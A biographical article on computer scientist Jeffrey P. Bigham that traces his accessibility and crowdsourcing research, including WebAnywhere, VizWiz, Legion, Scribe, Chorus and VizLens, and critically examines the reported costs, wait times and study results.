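# Jeffrey P. Bigham: a professional biography

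## Doctoral work on web access for blind people, 2003 to 2009

Jeffrey P. Bigham is an American computer scientist who builds technology for people with disabilities and studies how people work with AI systems. He graduated from Princeton University in 2003 and received his doctorate from the University of Washington in 2009. According to me.sh's *Jeffrey Bigham*, an unofficial profile, he became an assistant professor at the University of Rochester in July 2009, moved to Carnegie Mellon University in September 2013, and began working at Apple as well in July 2018. According to the biography for a talk by Bigham (2019), he started a research group on machine learning and accessibility at Apple. In a more recent talk at MIT, *Revisiting 7 Grand Challenges in Accessibility*, Bigham listed his posts as associate professor in Carnegie Mellon's Human-Computer Interaction and Language Technologies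 Institutes and Director of Human-Centered Machine Learning at Apple.

Most of his work is in accessibility and human-computer interaction (HCI). Accessibility is the degree to which people with disabilities can use a product, page or service, and also the research field that works on it. HCI is the field that designs computer systems and studies how people use them. His doctoral work centered on the screen reader, software that speaks what is on a screen and lets a blind person move through it by keyboard or touch. When the user reaches a link with the text "Google", the software says "Link Google". Shortcut keys let the user jump to the next heading, form field or table row without listening to everything in between.

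In 2008 a blind person away from home rarely found a computer with a screen reader. JAWS and Window-Eyes, the popular commercial screen readers, cost more than $1,000 a copy, according to *WebAnywhere*, Bigham, Prince and Ladner's main paper on the system described below. Free screen readers such as NVDA for Windows existed, but libraries and airports seldom let visitors install software. Narrator, the basic speech program included with Windows, was inadequate for web browsing. Pocket devices with speech or Braille cost about $1,000 to $5,000. The three researchers visited 15 public terminals around Seattle, in libraries, Internet cafes, college laboratories, business centers, a gym and a retirement community, and found no screen reader on any of them.

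Bigham came to web accessibility from computer science, which he had studied at Princeton. CTV News reported in 2008 that his only personal connection to the subject was through fellow students who were blind, and that he saw the area as wide open for programmers. At Washington, he and his adviser, Richard Ladner, a professor of computer science and engineering, started WebInSight, a project to improve web access for blind people. Academic Tree's *Jeffrey P. Bigham* lists his 2009 dissertation as *Intelligent interfaces enabling blind web users to build accessibility into the web*.

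A web page normally becomes accessible when its developer makes it so, and a blind visitor to a bad page can only complain or put up with it. Bigham's dissertation explored interfaces that let blind people improve web content independently, according to a summary by SIGACCESS, the computing profession's interest group on accessibility. For example, Accessmonkey, a tool listed in WebInSight's *Current Projects*, let people improve the pages they came across and share the changes with other users and with developers. Bigham also redesigned the interface for answering audio CAPTCHAs, the spoken puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. Blind users' success rate rose dramatically with the new interface, according to *Improving Access for Blind Web Users* (Mayer 2009), the notice for a talk he gave at MIT.

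### How blind people browsed

Guidelines for accessible web pages were already available by 2007, but many developers ignored them. It was less clear how this affected blind people's everyday browsing. Earlier researchers had mostly run automatic checks on pages or watched people carry out set tasks. In *WebinSitu*, Bigham, Cavender and colleagues (2007) instead recorded ten blind and ten sighted people for seven days, browsing on their own computers with their usual software and settings.

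Each participant set the browser to send its traffic through a proxy, a server between the browser and the web. The proxy logged every page and inserted a short JavaScript program that reported key presses, clicks, mouse movements and any change to the page after it had loaded. Nobody had to install anything, which mattered to participants who were wary of new software. Participants could also review their own records and delete any entries they liked; they deleted three in total. The week's data covered 21,244 page views, 7,161 of them by the blind group, and about 325 hours of browsing.

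These are the averages that Bigham and colleagues reported for the main comparisons, rounded:

| Measure | Blind participants | Sighted participants |
|---|---|---|
| Time to enter a Google query | 75 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Time to choose a search result | 155 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Quick departures and returns, per page | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Clicked images that had a suitable text description | 72% | 34% |
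| Changes to a page after loading, per page | 1.4 | 21.7 |
| Changed or added elements the person used, per page | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Pages containing Flash, a format for animation and sound | 17% | 16% |

The blind participants took more than four times as long as the sighted participants to choose a search result. Screen reader users hear a list one item at a time instead of glancing down it as sighted people do. The same difficulty probably explains why the blind participants followed links and quickly returned, which the researchers called probing. When exploring the text around a link is slow, following the link and coming back can be a quicker way to find out where it goes.

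The blind participants visited pages with accessibility faults about as readily as the sighted participants did. Such faults were common, and only about 57% of the images on the pages people viewed had a proper text description. To work around the faults, the blind participants used a mouse or simulated one from the keyboard on a quarter of their pages. One man explained that he often had to hunt for items that keyboard commands could not reach. The blind participants made little use of some remedies that developers had supplied. They came across 822 "skip links", which jump past menus to the main text, and followed 46 of them.

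Bigham and colleagues concluded that blind users tended to avoid pages that changed after loading. The contrast in the table is large, but the evidence is a little weaker than it suggests. There were ten people in each group, slightly more than half of them in engineering or science, and the difference in the number of page changes fell just short of statistical significance. A log of visits also omits pages that someone considered but didn't open, so a difference in taste could account for part of the gap. The finding that blind participants hardly ever used the changed elements, even on the pages they did visit, is firmer, and it fits what was then known about how badly screen readers handled such content.

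### WebAnywhere

Bigham built WebAnywhere with Craig Prince and Ladner for times when a blind person had no screen reader at hand. It was a screen reader that ran as a web page. A user could open it on any computer that could play sound, and it read aloud its welcome text and then any other page the user asked for. The download was less than 100 kilobytes. Serotek's System Access To Go, the nearest rival, required a download of more than 10 megabytes, along with Windows, Internet Explorer and permission to run programs.

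*Addressing Performance and Security in a Screen Reading Web Application*, by Bigham, Prince and Ladner, describes the engineering. When a user on a conference's home page presses Tab, for example, a script running in the browser catches the key press, moves its own cursor to the next link or form field and assembles the words to speak, such as "Link: Open Calls". It then requests a sound file of that phrase. If the browser has fetched the phrase recently, the file is still in its cache, where it stores recent downloads, and plays almost at once. Otherwise the request goes to the university's server, which looks in a much larger store on its own disk. If the phrase is missing there too, a text-to-speech program generates it. The server converts the result to an MP3 file and sends it back, and a sound player already present in the browser starts playing it before the whole file has arrived.

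Using one sound file per phrase was a compromise. One file per word would have made the best use of the caches, because words recur constantly, but the speech came out choppy. Speech for a whole page would have sounded smooth in a single file, but the user could not have skipped around in it.

A second obstacle was browser security. Browsers prevent a script from one website from reading another site's pages, but a screen reader that runs in a web page has to read them. WebAnywhere therefore fetched every page through a proxy, so that all pages seemed to come from WebAnywhere's own address. This alone would have let a malicious page read a user's email in another window, so WebAnywhere gave each site its own subdomain, and the browser could again keep Yahoo's pages apart from Google's. The researchers acknowledged that their handling of cookies, the small files by which sites recognize a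 visitor, still had gaps.

People doubted WebAnywhere's speed most. An installed screen reader generates speech on the user's computer with almost no delay, but WebAnywhere had to fetch it from a server. A blind user who presses a key has no sign that anything has happened until the sound arrives. "Pretty much everyone thought that this latency problem would kill us," Bigham told Cass (2009), in *Jeffrey Bigham*, a profile for the magazine *Technology Review*.

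The answer was to fetch speech before the user asked for it. While one phrase played, the script requested others in the background, so that they would already be in the browser's cache when their turn came. The difficulty lay in choosing which ones, and Bigham and colleagues tried three methods. The simplest went through the page from top to bottom. A second did the same but moved its starting point whenever the user skipped ahead. The third added a prediction of the user's next command, based on two things: the kind of element the user was on (a link, a form field or anything else) and the command the user had just given. For each such combination *w* the program kept a count *c* of how often each command *x* had followed, starting every count at 1. The estimated probability of a command was its share of the total:

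P(*x* | *w*) = *c*<sub>*w*</sub>(*x*) / Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *c*<sub>*w*</sub>(*y*)

When a person tabs from link to link, the count for pressing Tab on a link after a previous Tab soon becomes high, so the script fetches the next link's text first.

To test the predictions, the researchers replayed 1,522 commands recorded from three users. Their method predicted the next command correctly 72.4% of the time, compared with 74.5% for a simpler rule that assumed people would repeat their last command. They kept their method because it could adapt to people with other habits and offer a second guess. The correct command was among its top two guesses 87.3% of the time.

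The researchers then measured the delay before each sound. When five popular pages were read straight through on a fast connection, the delay averaged under half a second without fetching speech in advance and under a tenth of a second with it. People generally do not notice delays below about a fifth of a second. On a dial-up line, fetching in advance cut the average from more than two seconds to less than one. But blind users often skip around a page. When the researchers replayed the skipping recorded in a user test, the top-to-bottom method made dial-up delays on Gmail and Google longer than fetching nothing in advance, because it filled the line with speech nobody would hear. Position-tracking and prediction both did far better, and prediction clearly beat position-tracking on only one task, a survey form where people tabbed steadily from box to box. Cass credited the prediction model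 with the system's speed, but in these measurements simply tracking the user's position contributed at least as much.

### Tests and use

Eight blind people between 18 and 51 tried WebAnywhere for the main paper, two of them remotely. Each looked up a restaurant's phone number on Google, found out when the number 48 bus would next reach a particular stop, and read a message in a Gmail account. They then used WebAnywhere to fill in a web survey about it, with the researchers out of the room. All eight completed every task but found the system a bit tedious. Many said it was only slightly more tedious than their usual screen reader, which none of them would have given up. One participant disliked the system throughout. He helped to develop the NVDA screen reader and carried a copy on a USB key, which already worked on most of the computers he tried.

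Hardly anyone complained of delay, although the silence while a page loaded confused some participants. *WebAnywhere*, a short conference paper by Bigham, Prince and Ladner (2008), describes an earlier trial in which six blind people completed the same three everyday tasks with a little spoken coaching. None of them raised the system's responsiveness as a problem either. Participants in both trials already knew how to use a screen reader. The researchers also hoped to reach blind people who could not afford one, but they did not test anyone from that group. They reasoned that if experienced users could manage, others could learn.

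Blind users also had to open the talking web page on a computer that did not yet speak. Staff were available to help at 12 of the 15 Seattle terminals, and some users knew enough keyboard shortcuts to open the page alone. Fourteen of the 15 terminals could run the system, and the other had a faulty sound card.

The university opened WebAnywhere to the public in June 2008 and released its code for anyone to adapt. Librarians who wanted to make all their machines accessible on a small budget had already written to Bigham, according to the University of Washington's *Tool lets the blind surf Web anywhere* (2008). Lindsay Yazzolino, a blind 19-year-old student with a summer job at the university, told CTV News that she loved the price but wanted better search and fewer keystrokes. She had earlier helped to test the recording system for WebinSitu, so her opinion was not entirely independent.

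The University of Rochester reported in a 2009 press release that WebAnywhere had nearly 1,000 users a week. In *WebAnywhere*, a 2010 paper on what happened after the service's release, Bigham, Chisholm and Ladner counted a steady 600 to 700 unique visitors a week, with a marked rise in the last months of 2009. Their count left out the many people who seemed to be using the service for something other than its intended purpose, which may explain the difference. Because WebAnywhere fetched pages on the user's behalf, it could also get around internet filters, and high school students discovered that they could use it to reach their email and social networks at school.

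WebAnywhere also attracted users its developers had not planned for, including people with low vision or learning disabilities, special education teachers, and web developers checking their own pages. Bigham and colleagues added highlighting and a high-contrast view for those who could see the screen. The most frequent request was for languages other than English. A volunteer who wanted Cantonese wrote language support general enough that the system could soon speak more than 30 languages. Between November 2008 and May 2009, it had users in over 90 countries. The proxy was still the weak point. Many pages broke when the server rewrote their links, especially pages that relied heavily on JavaScript.

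According to the same paper, people called and wrote after the press coverage to say how happy they were that someone had finally found a way for blind people to use the web. They had never heard of screen readers, which had made this possible for at least fifteen years.

### TrailBlazer

Even with a screen reader, a blind user still has to find the right button on an unfamiliar page. Bigham, Lau and Nichols presented TrailBlazer, a tool to help with this search, in the last year of Bigham's doctorate (*Trailblazer*, 2009). It used CoScripter, a shared store of web tasks that people had recorded as steps in plain language, such as clicking the "Submit" button or typing a word into the search box. TrailBlazer guided the user through a recording one step at a time. It inserted each instruction into the page just before the relevant button or box, so that a screen reader would reach the instruction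 first. A keyboard shortcut carried out the step and moved on to the next.

Five blind people tried an early version of TrailBlazer and liked it, but it could not help with tasks nobody had recorded. So the researchers had it suggest actions. The user typed a short description of the goal, and the program ranked the actions possible on the current page by how well they fitted the description, the steps in the stored recordings and what the user had done so far. The user then heard the top few suggestions and picked one.

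Bigham, Lau and Nichols tested the ranking on 15 common tasks with a total of 102 steps. A typical step had about 42 possible actions. *Trailblazer* reports that the program ranked the right action first 41.4% of the time and in the top five 75.9% of the time. Five actions picked at random would have included it about 12% of the time. The test did not measure how much time the suggestions would save a blind user, or how much a wrong one would hinder someone who could not see at a glance that it was wrong. TrailBlazer was close to the dissertation's theme because one person's recorded path through a website helped the next person, and the website's owner did not have to change anything.

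### Honors

WebAnywhere won prizes before the public could use it. In May 2008 Bigham won the Accessible Technology Award for Interface Design in the Imagine Cup, Microsoft's programming contest for students, along with $8,000 and a trip to Paris, according to the University of Washington's launch announcement. By the following spring, Mayer reported, the project had also won the Andrew Mellon Award for Technology Collaboration and the Delegate's Award in the accessibility challenge at W4A, a conference on web accessibility. In August 2009 the National Center for Technology Innovation, which supports learning tools for students with disabilities, gave his team one of its five awards that year for a plan to use WebAnywhere and TrailBlazer with blind students, UW CSE reported.

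The best-known honor came the same summer, when *Technology Review*, MIT's magazine, put Bigham on its 2009 list of 35 innovators under 35 for WebAnywhere. The magazine chose the list from more than 300 nominees. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Alumni rank among top young innovators* noted two other Princeton graduates on the list, one for work on quantum computing and the other for work on evolution and genomes. The magazine listed Bigham as affiliated with the University of Rochester, where he had just become an assistant professor.

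## University of Rochester and answers from online workers, 2009 to 2013

In the autumn of 2009, soon after he joined Rochester's computer science department, Bigham was also a visiting scientist at CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, according to *Teaching the Web to Speak and Be Understood* (2009), Language Science UMD's notice for a talk he gave in Maryland. Most of the talk concerned WebAnywhere and his other doctoral projects, but he also promised early results from new work using the sensors in blind people's phones to connect them with remote workers who could see.

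The new work relied on crowdsourcing, which splits work into small tasks that many people do over the internet. Bigham found his workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people earn small sums for short tasks. Researchers already used it for jobs such as labeling pictures, where a delay did little harm. Bigham wanted a crowd-powered system, a program that sends the steps software cannot do to online workers while the user waits.

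In 2010 there were many such steps. A popular phone program that read printed text aloud cost $1,000, and programs like it often failed on product labels, street signs and handwritten menus.

### VizWiz

VizWiz was an iPhone application that let a blind person ask sighted strangers about a photograph. *VizWiz* by Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, which introduced the application, won the best paper award at UIST 2010, a conference on user interfaces, according to UW CSE's *"VizWiz" receives Best Paper Award at UIST 2010* (2010). Bigham's co-authors included Chandrika Jayant, a graduate student at the University of Washington; Robert C. Miller of CSAIL; and Tom Yeh of the University of Maryland.

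The user double-tapped the screen to take a picture, again to start recording a question, and once more to stop. The phone sent the picture and the recording to a server, where a speech recognition program tried to turn the question into text. It usually failed, so workers could also play the recording. They saw the picture on a web page and sent back an answer, which the phone's built-in screen reader spoke. Answers from other workers followed.

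Getting answers quickly was the hard part, because workers have to find a job on Mechanical Turk before doing it. Bigham and his co-authors wrote a program called quikTurkit that began recruiting workers before the user asked a question. When someone opened VizWiz, the phone alerted the server and quikTurkit started posting jobs. It posted up to 64 times as many as it needed, because workers would take only a fraction of them in the first few minutes. It also varied the titles and pay so that its jobs filled more of the first page of Amazon's listings.

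Each job consisted of three questions. Workers who arrived early practiced on questions that users had asked before. Whenever a worker finished a question, the website showed the one with the fewest answers, so a new question came next. Workers in the field test took an average of 36 seconds per question. Someone already at work would become free after about 18 seconds and need another 36 to answer, for a total of 54 seconds. With several people at work, the wait would be shorter because the first to finish would take the new question.

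One participant photographed a banknote and asked what denomination it was. A worker answered "20" after 24 seconds, and another gave the same answer five seconds later. Other questions took longer. A participant who asked what was in a can waited 183 seconds for the answer "chickpeas", and two more answers, "beans" and "Goya Beans", arrived after about nine minutes. The average cost in the test was seven cents per question, for 3.3 answers.

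The real cost was probably more than seven cents. The workers gave 3,987 answers, but only about 270 reached the participants. If workers finished the jobs they started, even the lowest rate of one cent per job comes to about 16 cents for each question a participant asked.

### The field test

Bigham and colleagues asked 11 blind iPhone users, aged 22 to 55, to use VizWiz at least once a day for a week. The users asked 82 questions, 22 of them about color. Only 55 of the photographs contained enough information for an answer. Seventeen photographs were too blurry and nine were too dark.

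The first answer was correct for 71 of the 82 questions, and every question had a correct answer by the third reply. The researchers counted accurate complaints, such as "the image is too blurry", as correct answers. But the user still had to decide which reply to believe. When someone asked about an oven's temperature setting, three workers answered 425, 400 and 450 degrees.

For a second version, the researchers added a warning for dark or blurry photographs and kept about eight workers on standby around the clock. Three of the original participants tried it for a day and asked 15 questions. They waited 27 seconds on average for a correct answer. Discover's *Crowdsourcing iPhone App Lets Sighted People Lend Their Eyes to the Blind* gave the same figure for the latest version, and the lab's own page, ROC HCI's *VizWiz*, advertised answers in under 30 seconds. Neither included the cost of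 the standby workers, which was $4.67 an hour, or about $112 over 24 hours and more than $7 for each question. The researchers replied that many users could share the cost, since the same workers could supply 700 answers an hour.

The published waiting times differ mainly because the conditions did:

| Version | Conditions | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| First version | All 82 questions; recruiting began when the user opened the app | 133 seconds on average |
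| First version, easiest questions | Seven questions with a usable photograph and correctly recognized speech | 67 seconds on average |
| Second version | 15 questions; about eight workers on standby | 27 seconds on average |
| Public app, spring 2012 | One month of questions sent to Mechanical Turk | 98 seconds (median) |

### The public app

Bigham's group released VizWiz Social, a free version for anyone with an iPhone, on May 31, 2011. In its first year, 5,329 people used it to ask 40,748 questions. Erin Brady, who worked with Bigham at Rochester, and colleagues including Meredith Ringel Morris of Microsoft Research examined a random sample of 1,000 questions in *Visual Challenges in the Everyday Lives of Blind People* (2013). Users wanted something identified in 41% of the sample, described in 24% and read aloud in 17%. Most of the remaining questions had no usable recording. People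 asked about frozen dinners, shirts, a rash on a baby's head and the lines on a pregnancy test.

Framing remained a problem. Only 18% of the photographs were free of faults in focus, lighting, framing or composition. One user photographed a box of food and asked how to cook it. Workers replied quickly to each picture, first that most of the box was out of frame and later that the instructions were probably on the other side, but it took the user more than ten minutes to get the instructions. Pairing one photograph with one question works badly when the user needs several attempts. In *Answering Visual Questions with Conversational Crowd Assistants*, Lasecki, Thiha and colleagues later tried conversation between the user and the workers.

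Wrong answers seem to have driven some people away. Brady and colleagues found that 13 of 100 randomly chosen users had received a wrong first answer to their first question. Nine of those 13 asked nothing more after that day, compared with 45 of all 100 users, though 13 people is a small sample.

The app also showed strangers whatever was in front of the camera. Users could avoid this by sending a question to their friends through Facebook, Twitter or email, but they rarely did. In *Investigating the Appropriateness of Social Network Question Asking as a Resource*, Brady, Zhong and colleagues (2013) gave active users $25 each for a month of questions and let them keep what they did not spend. Paid workers cost between one and 25 cents a question, and friends cost nothing. The 23 participants asked 170 questions and sent two of them to friends.

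All 12 participants who completed a questionnaire afterwards named paid, anonymous sources as their favorite. One liked that the workers might not know they were helping with an accessibility application. In the same paper's survey of 191 blind adults, those who held back from asking their online friends most often gave social reasons, such as not wanting to waste people's time. Friends can also learn things a user would rather keep private. The researchers gave the example of a letter that turns out to come from a debt collector.

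Anonymity protected users from embarrassment, which seems to have been their main concern, but it didn't hide a name on a pill bottle. Brady and Morris's team blurred identifying details in two of the photographs they published, one of them of medicine. The people who answered the questions had seen them unblurred.

### LocateIt

A blind person who asks what is in one can after another is often looking for a particular can. In *VizWiz::LocateIt*, Bigham, Jayant and colleagues tried to help the person find it. The user photographed the whole shelf and named the item, and a worker outlined it in the picture. The phone's computer vision was too weak to find an unfamiliar object by itself, but with the outline it only had to find the marked area again.

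The phone did this in two stages. From a distance, it used its compass and motion sensor to work out how far the user had to turn, and clicked faster as the camera neared the right direction. Close to the shelf, it divided each camera frame into blocks and compared their colors with those of the outlined object. The researchers had also tried matching fine visual details, but blur and poor light disrupted that method more easily.

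Seven people, four of them totally blind, used both LocateIt and a talking barcode scanner to look for a particular cereal box among 15 on a mock grocery shelf. LocateIt took 92 seconds on average and the scanner 86. The scanner led to the right box every time, while people using LocateIt picked the right box on their first try in only 12 of 21 attempts. Researchers had stood in for the online workers and answered in about ten seconds, instead of the nearly 30 they expected from Mechanical Turk, so a fair comparison would put LocateIt further behind. The first stage worked better, bringing people to the right part of the shelf in 31 seconds. LocateIt also needed no barcodes, so in principle it could help find a passport on a desk.

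### Legion

VizWiz could read out three different answers and let the user choose, but a robot cannot turn left and right at once. Walter Lasecki, another of Bigham's Rochester co-authors, led the work on this problem. *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces*, which Lasecki, Murray and colleagues presented at UIST in 2011, describes their solution, Legion. The original aim was an assistive robot that would mostly run by itself and call on people for new tasks.

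To use Legion, a person drew a box around part of the computer screen, described the task in plain language and named a price. Legion recruited workers with quikTurkit, showed them live video of the boxed area and collected their key presses and mouse clicks. The researchers tried five ways of turning several workers' commands into one stream: giving control to one worker, passing on everyone's commands, taking a vote every second, putting a randomly chosen worker in charge and replacing anyone who stopped responding, and letting the crowd in effect elect a leader.

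The election needed no ballots. Legion gave each worker *i* a weight *w*, and updated it after each short period *t* according to how closely the worker's commands resembled everyone else's:

*w*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t* + 1) = α *w*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) + (1 − α) cos(*a*<sub>*i*</sub>, *c*)

Here *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the mix of commands from that worker, and *c* is the mix from the whole crowd. The cosine is 1 when the two mixes match and 0 when they share no commands. The constant α, which is less than 1, sets how much a worker's past record counts. The worker with the highest weight took control for the next period, and Legion passed on that person's commands without delay.

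The main test was to drive a cheap camera robot around some obstacles to a tea kettle a few feet away. The robot drifted to the left when told to go straight. Each method had ten attempts of up to ten minutes:

| Method | Successful attempts | Average completion time |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 4 | 56 seconds |
| Everyone's commands | 8 | 206 seconds |
| Vote | 8 | 232 seconds |
| Random worker, replaced when inactive | 10 | 166 seconds |
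| Elected leader | 10 | 102 seconds |

Three students in the same building as the robot took 46 seconds on average. A lone online worker was nearly as quick but often left before reaching the kettle. Voting was slow, and a close vote could mix two sensible plans into a bad one, so that the robot started to the left of an obstacle and then veered right. An elected leader could stick to one plan. When workers had to copy a table from a photograph into a spreadsheet, voting failed all ten times, while an elected leader and a randomly chosen worker each succeeded nine times.

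Workers were frustrated when the robot didn't follow their commands, and several emailed to say so. Lasecki and colleagues had earlier tried showing them which command the crowd had chosen, but workers learned to copy it to raise their agreement scores, on which their bonuses depended. Because Legion let strangers operate a user's computer, it showed them only the boxed area and accepted only the keys and clicks the owner had allowed. The researchers admitted that this protection was incomplete. *Spoken Control of Existing Mobile Interfaces With the Crowd* (Lasecki and Bigham, 2013) describes a later version that controlled a phone and let the user pause or end the session to avoid giving workers sensitive information to type.

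### Scribe

Scribe, Legion's successor for live speech, combined what several people typed, whereas Legion had chosen among people's commands. Professional captionists for deaf and hard of hearing people charged $120 to $200 an hour in 2012, and customers had to book them in advance for at least an hour. Speech recognition was cheap but unreliable in ordinary rooms. In a chemistry lecture, it transcribed "two-fold axis" as "twenty four lexus". *Real-Time Captioning by Groups of Non-Experts* proposed using several people who could hear and type, none of them fast enough to keep up alone. Lasecki wrote the paper with Christopher Miller of Rochester, Raja Kushalnagar of the Rochester Institute of Technology, and others.

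Scribe needed to keep its workers from all typing the same easy words and missing the hard ones. It played the sound loudly to each worker for four seconds and quietly for the next six, and the loud periods came at different times for different workers. Workers typed about half of the words in their loud periods and no more than a quarter of the others. With this arrangement, two workers could cover half the speech, which otherwise took six.

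Suppose one worker typed "we have a crystal", another "have a crystal that has" and a third "has a two-fold axis". Scribe matched the words they had in common, allowing for typos from hitting neighboring keys, and built a network linking each word to the words that might come next. It weighted each link by the order in which workers had typed the words and by how often such sequences occur in English. Following the heaviest links gave "we have a crystal that has a two-fold axis". Finally, Scribe restored words that the path had missed but the workers' typing strongly supported.

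Twenty local participants captioned four five-minute extracts from MIT lectures. The researchers counted a word as covered if it appeared within ten seconds of the speaker saying it:

| Source of captions | Words covered |
|---|---|
| One worker, on average | 29% |
| Speech recognition | 32% |
| Scribe, ten workers | 74% |
| Professional captionist | 88.5% |

The paper's summary gives a higher figure, 93.2%, for ten workers. That is the share of words that at least one worker typed in time, so it is the most that a perfect merging program could have recovered. Scribe was faster than the professional, with an average delay of 2.9 seconds compared with 4.4, but much less accurate. At a setting that balanced completeness against accuracy, it made 45 errors for every 100 words spoken, compared with 11 for the professional and 63 for speech recognition. In *Online Quality Control for Real-Time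 Crowd Captioning*, Lasecki and Bigham also acknowledged that merging works best when the partial captions are correct and arrive within a few seconds.

The savings depended on how many typists were needed. Lasecki and colleagues hoped to hire students at $8 to $12 an hour, so ten would cost $80 to $120 an hour, not much less than the cheapest professional. Mechanical Turk was cheaper, with eighteen workers together typing 78% of the words, before any merging, for $13.84. Deaf readers had not yet tried the captions in a real class, so it was unclear how many errors they could tolerate.

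The National Science Foundation supported Scribe and gave Bigham a CAREER award, its grant for junior faculty who combine research with teaching. Carnegie Mellon dates the award to 2012. According to the University of Rochester, Henry Kautz, who chaired its computer science department, called Bigham "an up-and-coming leader" in his field. The following spring, *The New York Times* described VizWiz in an article on summoning online workers on demand. By then Bigham was about to join Carnegie Mellon, UW CSE noted.

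## Carnegie Mellon and the move from online workers to trained models, from 2013

Bigham moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in September 2013. He was an associate professor in its Human-Computer Interaction Institute (HCII) and scientific director of a five-year project on inclusive cloud and web computing, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *HCII's Jeffrey Bigham Named Sloan Research Fellow* (2014). The US Department of Education funded the project, which developed ways for people with disabilities to make full use of the internet. In February 2014, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation named Bigham one of 126 early-career researchers in the United States and Canada to receive a $50,000 fellowship.

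He later also held a post in the university's Language Technologies Institute (LTI). *Spring 2026 CHCI@VT Distinguished Speaker* (2026), Virginia Tech's notice for a talk he gave that February, lists him as an associate professor in both institutes. Lindahl's *SCS Researchers Take Aim at Bridging Long-Standing PDF Accessibility Gaps*, a Carnegie Mellon news article from April 2026, gives the same rank.

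At Rochester, Bigham had used online workers for the steps that software could not do. At Carnegie Mellon, he tried to automate those steps as software improved. *Jeff Bigham*, an undated statement of his research interests, lists this work first among his current projects. He was adding language technology to Chorus, speech recognition to Scribe, and computer vision to VizWiz and to Zensors, a system that answers questions about what a camera sees.

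### Chorus

Chorus was a chat assistant whose replies came from workers on Mechanical Turk. Walter Lasecki, who had led the work on Legion and Scribe, also led its original design, which did well in laboratory tests. The team opened Chorus to the public in May 2016. Ting-Hao Huang of Carnegie Mellon was the first author of the paper about that release, *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2016).

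A user sent a message through the chat service Google Hangouts. Chorus then advertised a job with ten places, and the workers who took them saw the conversation on a shared web page. Any of them could propose a reply or vote for someone else's. Chorus sent a reply to the user once 40% of the workers present supported it. Workers also kept a board of useful facts, such as the user's location, so that newcomers could catch up. They earned points for this work and for waiting while the user was silent, and the points became bonus pay.

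In the first month, 59 unpaid volunteers held 320 conversations, averaging 26 messages and about 11 minutes each. One woman found out which suitcases she could take on a flight. Other users collected gift ideas for a daughter, had a paragraph proofread, discussed their relationships, or practiced Spanish with a worker who happened to be a native speaker. Workers took 72 seconds on average to send the first reply, and in 88% of conversations they sent it within two minutes.

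Huang and colleagues put the cost at $28.90 a day, but this leaves out bonuses. With bonuses and Amazon's fee, a conversation cost $5.05 on average, or about $52 a day for the month's 320 conversations. Keeping ten workers on standby around the clock would have cost $115.20 a day in standby pay alone. The team later cut the cost to $2.29 a conversation, and the average wait for a first reply rose to 110 seconds.

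It was surprisingly hard to tell when a Chorus conversation was over. Someone had to decide, because Mechanical Turk pays by the task, and Chorus closed a conversation when two workers submitted their work. But people chatting with a friend often stop typing, so workers kept asking whether the user needed anything else. One user, who wanted advice on what to eat after dental surgery, asked why they kept asking. After another user said no, a worker offered cat jokes to anyone who typed "CATS", and the user typed it. A third user said thanks after 40 minutes of silence, but Chorus had already closed the conversation, so the message opened a new one and a worker asked how to help.

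Voting kept out most bad replies, but when only one or two workers had arrived, Chorus let them send replies without approval so that users would not wait too long. A user who asked how to back up a database got a link to a comedy video. One worker pressed a user for a real name, falsely claiming that the system had to verify it. Another filled the fact board with 50 copies of the letter "a".

The workers needed protection too. One user who thought a machine was answering sent them threats, hate speech and sexual messages, then apologized on learning that they were people.

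Voting also could not give the assistant a single identity. When users asked where it was, it answered "the United Kingdom" in one conversation and "Florida" in another. A user who asked about the Democratic presidential nomination got two answers for Bernie Sanders and one for Hillary Clinton. Legion had avoided this kind of inconsistency by putting one worker in charge at a time, but it controlled a robot, which did not have to keep its answers consistent from day to day.

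### VizLens

In *VizLens* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2016), the workers did their part once, in advance, and software did the rest. A University of Washington talk notice (2019) describes the paper's first author, Anhong Guo, as a doctoral candidate in the HCII.

Flat control panels are hard for blind people to use. Guo and colleagues watched a blind woman cook at home and interviewed six blind people about their appliances. The interviewees could usually find the panel on a microwave but not the button they wanted, and touchpads were making this harder. They disliked having to ask for help so often. Braille stickers work only where somebody has put them, and fewer than one in ten blind Americans read Braille. VizWiz users often asked about panels, but an answer such as "the stop button is in the middle of the bottom row" is hard to follow with a fingertip.

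A VizLens user photographed the panel and gave it a name. Workers first checked that the picture showed the whole panel clearly, and the app asked for another if most of them said no. The workers then drew a box around the panel and estimated how many buttons it had. Next, several workers outlined and labeled the buttons at the same time. At first they tended to start at the top left and label the same buttons, so the researchers spread them out by adding an arrow pointing to a random spot on the picture.

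From then on, the user pointed the phone at the appliance and moved a finger over the panel. A server matched each camera image to the labeled photograph and identified the button under the fingertip, and the phone spoke the button's name. On a laptop, the matching ran only once every two seconds, too slowly to follow a moving finger. A rented server with a graphics processor raised this to about eight times a second, with a delay of a fifth of a second. The user could also choose a button and have the app guide the finger to it.

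Ten blind participants operated several appliances with VizLens that they could not otherwise have used. Labeling a panel took eight minutes, cost $1.15, and was 99.7% accurate. The price compares well with VizWiz because a panel needs labeling only once, while VizWiz needed workers for every question. Eight minutes is a long time to wait at an unfamiliar machine, so the system suited a kitchen at home or at work better than a ticket kiosk.

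A second version of VizLens added text recognition for digital displays and could follow panels whose buttons change. Guo returned to touchscreens whose contents change in *StateLens* (2019), and also developed Facade, which produces tactile overlays for appliances. By the time Guo was an assistant professor at the University of Michigan, VizLens no longer used online workers. In the phone app described in the University of Michigan's *New apps for visually impaired users provide virtual labels for controls*, text recognition finds the labels. This removes the wait for workers, but the app cannot name a button marked only with a symbol.

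### The VizWiz dataset

In visual question answering, a computer program answers a question about a picture, asked in ordinary language. Researchers train and test these programs on large collections of pictures, questions and answers. By 2018 there were many such collections, but sighted people or computer programs had made up the questions, and most of the pictures came from the web. By then the VizWiz app had gathered 72,205 questions from 11,045 people who wanted to know the answers.

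*VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) turned these questions into a public dataset. Danna Gurari of the University of Texas at Austin was first author, and Guo and Bigham were among the co-authors. The researchers started with the 48,169 questions whose askers had agreed to share them. Workers transcribed the recordings so that nobody could recognize a voice, and the researchers removed hidden data, such as location, from the photographs.

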